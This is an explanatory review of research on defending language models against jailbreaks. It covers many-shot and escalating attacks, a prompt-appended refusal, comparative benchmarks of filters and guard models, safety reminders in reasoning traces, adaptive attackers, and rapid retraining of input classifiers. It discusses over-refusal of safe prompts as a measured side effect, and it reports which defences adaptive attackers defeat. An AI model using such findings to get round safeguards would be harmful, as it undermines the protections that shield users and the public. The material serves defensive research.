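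Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) selected this example from 256 candidates in *Safety at One Shot*, an earlier paper on repairing models that had lost their safety training through fine-tuning. Ten passes of training on it alone cut attack success from 95.5% to zero in a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. Chen and colleagues put the same text in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

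The safety example's effect depended mostly on where it was placed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many-shot attacks succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests without a defence. The safety example reduced this to 58.0% at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. Similarly, Anil and colleagues had already found that refusal examples at the start reduced attack success only from 61% to 54%, while written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%.

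Those warnings contained no example, so the position may matter more than the example does. Chen and colleagues did not try a plain safety instruction at the end, or a different refusal, and either might work as well as the refusal they borrowed.

### Why one refusal might outweigh many bad examples

Chen and colleagues explain the attack as a temporary form of fine-tuning. They recorded a model's activations for one harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bad examples. In both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. A mathematical approximation then gives the shift for a request x after N examples:

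ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x)·∇Lᵢ

Z stands for the activations, Lᵢ for the training error on bad example i, and η for the step size. The gradients (∇) measure how Z and Lᵢ change with small changes in the weights. According to the formula, reading the examples moves the activations in the same direction as a training step on them would. A refusal should move the activations in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues argue that its effect is unusually strong because safety training has taught the model to answer a huge variety of harmful requests with a narrow set of refusals, so the signal from a refusal is concentrated, unlike the diffuse signal from the bad examples.

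This account has several weaknesses. The formula averages over the N examples, so unless η also grows, it doesn't explain why more examples do more damage. Models such as Llama and Qwen also compute each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so a refusal placed after the request can't change the request's own activations, although the theory says it does. It can only affect what the model computes next, including its reply. Chen and colleagues also show no measurements of the activations with the safety example in place.

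The account by Bigelow and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation. An assistant that answers everything would almost never refuse, so even one refusal is strong evidence that the assistant is not of that kind. On this explanation alone, the refusal should work about as well at the start of the prompt as at the end. The placement results would fit better if the model also gave extra weight to recent text, but nobody has tested this combination directly.

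### Attack success and effects on ordinary use

The main tests used harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, with a guard model as the judge. They included many-shot attacks and conversations that escalate gradually towards a harmful request. The table gives attack success in percent, without and then with SafeEnd.

| Model | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Escalation, HarmBench | Escalation, AdvBench |
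|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5 → 4.2 | 74.8 → 4.5 | 77.0 → 0.0 | 86.2 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5 → 3.5 | 43.5 → 3.8 | 48.8 → 0.0 | 46.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 → 4.5 | 10.1 → 4.3 | 46.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 → 4.2 | 10.2 → 4.0 | 57.0 → 0.0 | 88.9 → 0.0 |

The many-shot gains are large for the two small models and modest for the other two, which already resisted about 90% of these attacks. More surprisingly, the success rate of a second attack, which unfolds over several turns, also fell to zero on every model and both benchmarks. The theory behind SafeEnd concerns long runs of bad examples, so perfect results on a different kind of attack need independent replication.

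It is also unclear how long the prompts were. Chen and colleagues label these results as coming from 32 bad examples. But in their separate test of prompt length, Llama reached 63.5% at 64 examples, and Qwen was at 22.0% with 32 examples and reached 39.5% only at 256. The figures without a defence therefore probably come from prompts with more than 32 examples.

SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose from 9.0% to 9.2% for Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% for Qwen. On OKTest, a set of everyday harmless questions, refusals rose from 8.0% to 8.4% for Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% for Qwen. Scores on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science, conversation and long documents fell for all four models, by at most 0.7 points.

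We can't calculate a fair d' from these figures, because the harmful requests followed long runs of bad examples and the harmless ones in XSTest and OKTest did not. A better test would put both kinds of request after the same examples. Some legitimate prompts also resemble attacks. A content moderator might show a model a hundred labeled abusive messages and ask it to label the next one. SafeEnd would place a refusal directly after that request. Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for such tasks.

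### Cost compared with other defences

Chen and colleagues measured the overhead on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 examples in the prompt. The attack success column below comes from their main HarmBench test of many-shot attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Training time | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.5% | – | – |
| SafeEnd | Adds one refusal at the end | 4.2% | None | About 0.05 s |
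| In-context defence | Adds ten safety examples | 55.0% | None | About 0.3 s |
| Perplexity filter | Checks for improbable text | 56.5% | None | About 0.9 s |
| Goal prioritization | Writes and ranks five replies | 52.0% | None | About 7.5 s |
| MTSA | Safety fine-tuning on conversations | 28.0% | 5.5 hours | None reported |
| MUSE | Safety fine-tuning on conversations | 25.0% | 4.2 hours | None reported |

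SafeEnd's delay is too short for most users to notice, but over about 300,000 requests it would add up to the 4.2 hours that MUSE needed for training. A busy service would quickly receive that many requests, though the comparison is rough because a server can process many requests at once and training may occupy several processors. SafeEnd's main advantages in this table are that it worked much better and that deployers can use it on models whose weights they don't control.

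But the table leaves out stronger competitors. MTSA and MUSE target harmful conversations in general, whereas *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) fine-tuned the same Llama model on about 4,000 examples that included many-shot attacks followed by proper responses. This almost eliminated successful attacks with up to 48 bad examples and reduced over-refusal. Even without fine-tuning, stripping incoming text of the markers that separate user and model turns stopped the attacks in three of four test sets. SafeEnd should be compared directly with both methods.

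Ackerman and Panickssery also found that fine-tuning substantially reduced how much each extra bad example helped the attack, whereas Anil and colleagues found that it mostly delayed the attack. The two studies used different models and training data, and Ackerman and Panickssery's set-up limited their tests to roughly 8,000 tokens.

### Longer prompts, newer models and adaptive attackers

SafeEnd remained effective as the number of bad examples grew from 32 to 256. Attack success stayed at about 4% or less for Llama and Qwen, and below 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which reached 10.7% and 12.1% without SafeEnd. This is good evidence within that range, but a slow loss of resistance can go unnoticed when success rates are this low. It would show up in the log-probabilities used in Anil and colleagues' formula. Chen and colleagues did not report those, although they could have measured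 them on the two open models.

The prompts were also short by current standards. Chen and colleagues report average prompt lengths for eight models, ranging from 1,647 to 5,330 tokens. Anil and colleagues tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens on Claude 2.0 and found that harmful replies were still increasing.

Length alone can change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding that contained no bad examples. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less, and GPT-5's stayed high. Nobody knows whether adding one example of a refusal at the end would keep a model's refusal rate stable under those conditions, or whether it would make an agent abandon long, harmless tasks.

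Chen and colleagues tested no model newer than the Gemini 2.5 family. Dai and Patel's results show that the weakness persists in some 2026 models, such as Gemma-4-31B, so SafeEnd may still be useful for them. It could do little for a model like GPT-OSS-20B, which already resists bad examples well.

The tests also included no attacker who knew about the defence. The escalating attacks adapt to the model's replies but were not designed to get round this refusal, and Chen and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work. This is a serious gap because the added text is public and identical on every request, so an attacker can prepare for it. Varying the refusal might make that harder, but the experiments cover only one wording. For now, SafeEnd is worth trying for an operator who controls the input to a vulnerable model but not its weights, provided other safeguards stay in place.

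## Jailbreak defences compared on safety, side effects and running cost

SafeEnd is one of many published defences that don't change the model's weights, and their inventors usually test them on different models and benchmarks. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 of these defences on the same six small open models from 2024. They measured how often each model still answered unsafe requests, how often it refused safe ones, how well it did on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and how much time and energy each reply took. No defence did well on all four measures, and several made some models answer more unsafe requests than before.

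### How the defences work

The simplest of the 11 is a perplexity filter. Some automated attacks add a string of gibberish to a request, so the filter uses a language model to measure how improbable the text is. For a prompt of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter blocks any prompt above a chosen threshold.

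Two defences check the model's output. Meta's Llama Guard model reads the finished reply and labels it safe or unsafe. Self-Exam asks the original model whether its own reply is harmful. In both cases the software replaces a flagged reply with a refusal, so the user has to wait for the reply and then for the check.

Six defences work on the request before the model answers it:

- Self-Reminder adds a short safety instruction.
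- ICD, the in-context defence, adds examples of refusals.
- PriorityGoal adds a prompt of about 750 to 850 tokens that puts safety ahead of helpfulness.
- Intention Analysis has the model work out what the user wants before it replies.
- Self-Defend has a copy of the model judge whether the request is harmful.
- Self-Paraphrase has the model reword the request and answer the new version.

The last two defences alter the prompt to try to break attacks that depend on its exact wording. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on every copy and decides by majority vote. Retokenization splits words into unusual pieces.

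### Results on six models

The results varied widely, as the table below shows for Mistral-7B. The unsafe and safe prompts come from XSTest, and the ordinary questions come from Open Assistant, a collection of real user queries. GSM8K is a set of maths word problems.

| Defence | Unsafe requests accepted | XSTest safe prompts fully refused | Ordinary questions fully refused | GSM8K accuracy | Seconds per reply |
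|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.55 | 12.3 |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 0.55 | 13.5 |
| Llama Guard | 25.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.55 | 12.3 |
| Self-Exam | 25.6% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 0.55 | 13.7 |
| Self-Reminder | 27.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.54 | 9.2 |
| ICD | 35.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 0.54 | 8.6 |
| PriorityGoal | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.48 | 9.7 |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 0.01 | 10.3 |
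| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 0.01 | 13.1 |
| Self-Paraphrase | 31.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.32 | 18.0 |
| Retokenization | 25.5% | 12.9% | 29.0% | 0.32 | 9.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 0.44 | 74.8 |

Self-Defend cut acceptance of unsafe requests from 28% to 1%, by far the largest improvement. But with this defence Mistral fully refused 80.8% of XSTest's safe prompts and two thirds of ordinary questions, which would make it useless as an assistant. Llama Guard stopped few unsafe replies and appears to have almost no side effects in this table. Its main side effect was lower accuracy on exam questions in particular subjects. Mistral's accuracy fell from 42% to 14% in health and from 24% to 9% in law, perhaps because the guard blocked answers that resembled medical or legal advice.

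The refusal rates can also be used to estimate whether Self-Defend helped the models tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The paper does not report d' or c, and the values below are approximate calculations from its published rates. They count only full refusals of safe prompts and include the standard correction for Gemma's perfect score.

| Model | Unsafe requests accepted | Safe prompts fully refused | d' | c |
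|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% → 8.5% | 6.8% → 21.6% | 2.4 → 2.2 | 0.3 → −0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% → 0.0% | 6.4% → 53.2% | 2.7 → 2.7 | 0.1 → −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% → 1.5% | 4.8% → 17.2% | 3.1 → 3.1 | 0.1 → −0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% → 1.0% | 0.4% → 80.8% | 3.2 → 1.5 | 1.0 → −1.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.5% → 2.0% | 0.8% → 34.4% | 2.9 → 2.5 | 1.0 → −0.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% → 0.5% | 8.0% → 52.4% | 2.4 → 2.5 | 0.2 → −1.3 |

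d' hardly changed in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, so Self-Defend had much the same effect as a strict system prompt. Self-Defend made discrimination much worse in Mistral. Mistral's starting d' of 3.2 is uncertain because the undefended model fully refused only one safe prompt, but d' still falls from about 2.3 to 1.5 when partial refusals are also counted.

PriorityGoal's effect depended heavily on the model. It cut acceptance of unsafe requests from 18.09% to 7.5% in DeepSeek, the best result of any defence on that model, but raised it from 7.5% to 25.63% in Llama. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 0.81 to 0.08 in Llama and from 0.80 to 0.02 in Qwen. Zhang and colleagues don't explain these falls. A long prompt is unlikely to remove a model's ability to do arithmetic, so the replies may have been refusals or in a format the scoring program could not read.

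SmoothLLM needed the most computation of the defences because it generates a reply for every altered copy of the prompt. On Llama, the average reply took 75.2 seconds instead of 12.5, and energy use rose from 3,005 to 17,883 joules, both increases of about 500%. The delay was similar on the other five models. With SmoothLLM, Llama accepted 7.0% of unsafe requests instead of 7.5%, a difference of one prompt, and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 0.55.

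A defence's speed can also be misleading. ICD and Self-Reminder made Mistral faster than it was with no defence, because its replies became shorter. Whether users would welcome the shorter replies depends on what the model left out.

### Problems with the recommendations

Zhang and colleagues recommend the perplexity filter as the default for general-purpose assistants, Llama Guard for consumer products with moderate risk, Self-Defend where safety matters most, and SmoothLLM for services that face sophisticated attackers. Their own results are strong evidence against the first recommendation, because the perplexity filter improved safety only slightly and refused too many ordinary questions for a general-purpose assistant to be usable. It lowered acceptance of unsafe requests by 3.5 percentage points on Phi and by at most one point on the other five models, while full refusals of ordinary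 questions rose from 1.6–2.8% to 42.9–44.9%.

The perplexity filter was chosen because it cost little to run and barely changed accuracy on exam-style benchmarks. But real users often type short, misspelled or oddly phrased questions, which the filter could easily flag as attacks. The benchmarks would not have revealed this problem because exam questions are long and carefully written, so they have low perplexity.

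A higher threshold would block fewer ordinary questions, but the filter might then catch almost no jailbreaks. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a standard set of plain harmful requests. Their filter had the lowest false-alarm rate of the 13 defence set-ups they compared but let through 95.8% of jailbreaks on average.

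The case for Llama Guard is also weaker than it looks. With the guard in place, acceptance of unsafe requests rose by about two percentage points in DeepSeek and Gemma. The guard can only block finished replies, so these rises must come from random variation in the replies or the labelling. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval around a rate of 18% is about 5 points either way, so many of the small differences between defences are weak evidence that one is better than another.

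The paper also describes some of its data incorrectly. It lists XSTest as having 250 unsafe and 200 safe prompts, but these numbers are reversed. Most of the rates for unsafe prompts are multiples of 0.5%, which fits 200 prompts, and most of those for safe prompts are multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250. The paper also describes 1,000 Open Assistant questions, but most of the rates fit a total of about 254. Partial refusals seem to include full refusals for some models but not others, since the two rates add up to more than 100% in two cases. None of these problems changes the main results, but the partial-refusal rates can't be safely compared across models.

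The most important limitation is that the unsafe XSTest prompts ask for something harmful outright, so Zhang and colleagues did not test any of the defences against jailbreaks, which most of them are meant to stop. Their experiments therefore do not support the advice to use SmoothLLM against sophisticated attackers.

### Defences against disguised requests

In a separate survey, *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 defences on plain and disguised requests. The plain requests again came from XSTest. To create the disguised ones, the researchers applied nine jailbreak methods to 50 harmful requests. The table shows selected results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

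| Defence | Plain unsafe requests answered | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Safe prompts refused | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 6.5% | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 |
| Intention Analysis | 0.5% | 4.2% | 32.4% | 15.7 |
| SafeProbing | 2.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 15.5 |
| Goal prioritization | 0.0% | 6.2% | 17.6% | 14.3 |
| Self-Reminder | 2.0% | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 |
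| SmoothLLM | 8.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 59.3 |
| ICD | 2.0% | 20.2% | 7.2% | 13.3 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 14.2 |

Paraphrasing looks worse than no defence when tested on plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks succeeded less often against it than against any other defence except Prompt Guard, which refused everything. This makes sense, because rewording can remove a jailbreak's disguise but leaves a plain harmful request much as it was. However, with paraphrasing the model refused a third of the safe prompts and took three times as long to reply.

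Goal prioritization, the technique behind PriorityGoal, made Llama-3.1-8B answer far more unsafe requests in one of the two studies and none in the other. Differences in the prompt, the surrounding software or the judge could explain the conflicting results. A deployer therefore can't assume that a defence will work as published, even on the same model, and needs to test the exact version they plan to use.

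SafeProbing is the most promising defence in the table. On Llama, it cut jailbreak success from 34.0% to 5.1% without increasing refusals of safe prompts. On Qwen3.5-4B, however, refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.4% to 7.6%, and the average response time almost doubled, from 72 to 141 seconds. Mia and colleagues report results for the nine jailbreak methods only for Llama, so it is unclear whether Qwen gained as much protection.

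On a single score combining safety, usefulness and speed, the undefended model came second for Llama and third for Qwen. That ranking uses the XSTest results, on which both models were already quite safe, and leaves out the 34% success rate of jailbreaks, so it is a poor reason to go without a defence.

SmoothLLM did worse still in the earlier survey by Wang and colleagues, raising average jailbreak success on Llama-3-8B from 23.7% to 30.3%. It cut the success of attacks that add an optimised string of characters from 13% to 2%, but most attacks today don't use such strings. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons step by step about each request before the main model sees it, did best, lowering average jailbreak success to 13.5%. However, it was among the slowest defences and used the most memory.

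This conflict between protection, usefulness and cost also appears in robots and other embodied agents. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found it consistently across six defences and five attacks. A defence that adjusts a model's activations may be an exception. In *TERM* (2026), it blocked more jailbreaks than seven rivals on three models and had the lowest rate of over-refusal. The defence's developers ran that comparison, so it needs an independent test.

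### Safety reminders for reasoning models

Most of the defences described so far add prompts or checks around the model. Reasoning models offer another place to intervene because they write a long thinking trace before answering. In theory, they can use this trace to consider whether a request is harmful. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested that idea on four open reasoning models in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* and found little support for it.

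A simple classifier trained on the activations at the first token of the trace predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (chance is 50%). Traces were then cut short, and the model finished each one eight times from the same point. After only a fifth of the trace, the eight endings nearly always agreed on whether to refuse.

Ri and colleagues next tried three fixes that add safety text to the trace. SafePath starts the trace with a sentence about thinking of safety first. PSR checks at intervals whether the text so far is harmful, and rewrites the latest part if it is. SafeRemind adds a question about possible harm when the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next word. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts answered, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

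| Model | No fix | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 30.7 / 49.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 31.9 / 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 22.5 / 48.8 |

Whenever a fix reduced harmful answers, it also increased refusals of harmless prompts. Phi-4-Reasoning fared worst, refusing a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones with each of the three fixes. Olmo became slightly better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its rates imply that d' rose from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.6, which is still very low.

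These figures make the problem look worse than it is in everyday use, because the harmful prompts came from two difficult benchmarks made up mostly of jailbreaks, and the harmless ones came from sets designed to provoke refusals. The figures are still useful for comparing a model with and without a fix.

The traces give some idea of why the reminders didn't help more. Ri and colleagues counted how often a trace switched between leaning towards an answer and towards a refusal. Even without a fix, most switches had no measurable effect on the outcome. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the fixes cut the number of switches by 78% to 95%. The added text seems to have pushed the model towards refusal instead of prompting it to weigh the request.

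Fine-tuning on safety reasoning did not reliably reduce both harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts. ThinkSafe cut harmful answers in Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1, which uses only 1,000 examples, had the opposite effect in GPT-OSS-20B, lowering refusals of harmless prompts from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising harmful answers from 26.5% to 71.7%.

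### What happens when the attacker tries again

All the comparisons above depend on the attacks chosen for the test, and most of those attacks do not adapt to the defence. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured how much difference adaptation makes. They tested defences on 300 HarmBench requests, first with one fixed prompt per request and then against another small language model, which could make ten attempts and revised its prompt after each failure.

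The comparison covers three defences in both settings. The self-reminder adds a safety note after the user's message. Spotlighting puts markers around the message and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. The layered defence combines both, then has the same model review its own reply in a fresh context without the attacker's message. The first four columns below show attack success rates, and the last two show refusal rates on XSTest's safe prompts, all in percent.

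| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts | Safe refused, Qwen | Safe refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 22.8 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 19.6 | 25.6 |

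Attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points when the attacker could try again. On Qwen, the layered defence stopped 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on the fixed benchmark, but only 39% when the attacker had ten attempts. On Llama, its protection fell much less, from 82% to 75%.

The fixed benchmark also did not show which defence was stronger. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting looked about equally good, at 8.0% and 7.0%, but when attackers had ten attempts, spotlighting was almost twice as easy to defeat as the self-reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a persistent attacker can talk the model out of treating a message as data, while a plain statement of a safety duty gives the attacker less to argue against.

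Most of the attacker's advantage on Qwen came from repeated attempts. In a smaller test on 100 requests, an attacker who saw the model's replies defeated the layered defence on 48, and one who learned only that each attempt had failed defeated it on 41, a difference that was not statistically significant. Vaguer refusal messages would therefore probably do little to stop such an attacker, but limiting the number of attempts might help more.

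Ten attempts succeeded on 45% of requests, whereas ten independent attempts with a 9.7% chance each would have succeeded on about 64%. Some requests seem to be consistently hard to jailbreak, while others succeed quickly. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent can therefore overstate the danger from a particular attacker, although a stronger attacker, or one with more attempts, would probably have done better.

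Most of the layered defence's gain on the fixed benchmark came from reviewing the reply. On Qwen, the two input measures together allowed 18.3% of attacks to succeed, hardly better than spotlighting alone, and adding the review cut this to 9.7%. The review also caused relatively few of the unnecessary refusals, 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. Using the review alone might therefore give a better balance, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test that. The review needs one extra pass, in which the model reads the reply and writes a single word, so it should take much less computation than SmoothLLM.

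The layered defence made the models more resistant to jailbreaks but slightly worse at telling safe from unsafe plain requests. Refusals of safe prompts rose by 10 points on Qwen and almost 18 on Llama, while refusals of plainly unsafe requests hardly changed. As a result, d' on XSTest, which measures how well a model separates the two, fell from about 2.5 to 2.1 on Qwen and from 3.2 to 2.7 on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that the defence does not work simply by refusing more, which is true for plainly unsafe requests but not for safe ones.

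They also calculate how far each defence lowers ten-attempt attack success for every point of extra refusals. On Qwen, the reduction was 11.7 points for the self-reminder and 2.9 for the layered defence. But the self-reminder's extra refusals on Qwen amounted to only three prompts, and on Llama the figures were about 2.1 and 2.0, so its apparent advantage may not carry over to other models.

Other studies confirm that fixed tests underestimate adaptive attackers. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two adaptive attacks defeated both Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor, a defence that looks up relevant safety rules. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that adapted over several turns succeeded on 91% of requests to an undefended Llama-3-8B. The best of their 13 set-ups lowered that only to 64%.

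*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers agents that encounter planted instructions. Defences that did well on a fixed test let up to 50% of adaptive attacks succeed. That gap is probably exaggerated, because the fixed test used 420 cases and the adaptive test used 40 chosen for their vulnerability. Bayoumi and colleagues used the same 300 requests in both settings, so their comparison is fairer.

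The eight adaptive runs took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, or about four minutes per request, so the deployer of a small open model could repeat the test before choosing a defence. Reusing successful prompts from another model would be a poor substitute, because only 7% of the prompts that defeated a defended Qwen also worked when replayed once on Llama with the same defence.

Bayoumi and colleagues first applied their layered defence only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky, to spare harmless users the extra refusals. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The team then removed the classifier and applied the defence to every request, because a filter that controls other protections leaves the model exposed whenever it misses an attack.

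## An input filter retrained on a few observed jailbreaks

The defences in the previous comparison stayed fixed across repeated attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that any fixed defence will eventually fail, since attackers had publicly broken even leading ones within hours of release. They proposed spotting successful jailbreaks quickly and updating the filter to block the whole class each one belongs to.

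The filter is a guard model that reads each request before the main model does. The method relies on a slower check by a person or a larger model to identify successful jailbreaks after the reply has been sent.

### From one jailbreak to an updated filter

An update starts when the operator finds a successful jailbreak. A language model then summarises its strategy and writes many variants that apply it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this step jailbreak proliferation. The operator updates the filter using the variants and harmless requests, then deploys the new version.

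The variants matter because the filter can't learn from a single example which of its features are important. If the only example is a question about identity theft set in a screenplay, the filter might learn to block questions about identity theft, or screenplays, or only that exact text. From variants that use the screenplay framing for other harmful requests, it learns that the framing matters, and from harmless requests for screenplays, it can learn not to block a prompt for the framing alone.

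Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the variants.

| Method | What the update does | What happens to each new request |
|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | A model writes text patterns that match known jailbreaks but not harmless prompts | The software blocks any request that matches a pattern |
| Fine-tuned guard | Further training changes the guard model's weights | The guard reads the request as before |
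| Embedding classifier | A small statistical classifier learns from numerical summaries of prompts | The software summarises the request and classifies it |
| Guard with examples | The software stores the jailbreaks and variants | The guard reads the request with the five most similar stored examples |
| Defence prompt | A model writes safety reminders that stop known jailbreaks | The software adds the reminder written for the most similar jailbreak |

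They tested these on RapidResponseBench, their benchmark of six jailbreak strategies, including fictional framing, encoded text and gradual escalation. Llama Guard 2 filtered inputs to GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. One set of test attacks used the same strategies as the observed examples, and another used altered versions, for instance with a different code or an extra layer of disguise.

### Why fine-tuning the guard worked best

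Fine-tuning the guard after observing one example of each strategy cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on the altered versions. The larger factor is imprecise because each test set contained at most about 1,700 attacks. Even if all had succeeded before the update, a 240-fold reduction would leave only about seven successes. One or two more successes would change the factor considerably, but the reduction would still be very large.

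Search patterns also did well on the same strategies, achieving a more than 15-fold reduction from one example. Both they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. For search patterns this is expected, because they match exact text and a small change of wording can defeat them.

Fine-tuning probably did best because it can learn from thousands of variants and starts with a guard that already recognises much harmful content. The guard with examples starts from the same model but is given only five examples at a time. The experiments on the number of variants support this explanation. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over both test sets. With 1,000 attempted variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The same increase only halved attack success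 for search patterns and the embedding classifier. The defence prompt beat both fine-tuning and search patterns when there were no variants, but it hardly improved as the number grew.

The quality of the variants mattered less than their number. Peng and colleagues used models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters to write the variants. Attack success against the fine-tuned guard was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. The other methods gained little from stronger models. An operator with a limited budget should therefore probably generate more variants before paying for a better model to write them.

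Some variants were faulty. One was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to make an emergency warning signal from household items. The filter is trained to treat such a request as a jailbreak, so it may learn to block the framing even when the request inside it is harmless.

### Harmless requests and the limits of the benchmark

All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Fine-tuning increased them least, partly because Peng and colleagues reset the guard's blocking threshold after training to keep its refusal rate on the training data the same. The guard then blocked far more attacks at almost the same false-alarm rate, so d' must have risen on these requests.

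However, the test was easy. The guard's harmless training examples also came from WildChat, so they were similar to the test requests. Automatic tools had removed inappropriate content from the version of WildChat that Peng and colleagues used, so harmless questions that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, were probably rare.

The benchmark also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the update. The altered attacks are a good test of whether the filter learned more than the original wording, but the researchers designed them in advance and didn't revise them when they failed. Long prompts are another gap, because the guard could read only 8,192 tokens and the software cut out the middle of anything longer.

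### A test on attacks from real people

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test, which used about 16,000 prompts from people the company had invited to break an earlier set of filters. Anthropic sorted the prompts by date, generated variants from the earlier half and trained a new classifier on them. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

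This result is stronger evidence than the benchmark because people wrote the attacks and changed their approach over time. But the later attackers faced the old filter and had no chance to respond to the new one. The same people may also have contributed similar attacks to both halves.

The new classifier blocked more harmless material, with false positives on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. If every failed attack counts as a correct block, the filter became better at separating attacks from ordinary biology (d' rose from about 2.1 to 3.3) but also stricter (c fell from about −0.2 to −0.9). Anthropic suggests adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data, which seems likely to help.

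Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another one to two hours, although deployment could add days. Anthropic adopted the method for the classifiers guarding Claude Opus 4 and aimed to strengthen them within days to weeks of finding a jailbreak (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Training is therefore a small part of the delay, and an operator who wants faster protection would gain more from speeding up detection and deployment.

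### What deployed classifiers cost to run

Retraining a filter adds little or nothing to the overhead of running it, but the filter has to check every request. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for this overhead. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. A language model generates their training examples from a constitution, a set of written rules that list permitted and forbidden content. The company can therefore cover a new kind of harm by changing the rules and generating more examples.

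Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% on automated tests. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant rise according to the accompanying web page.

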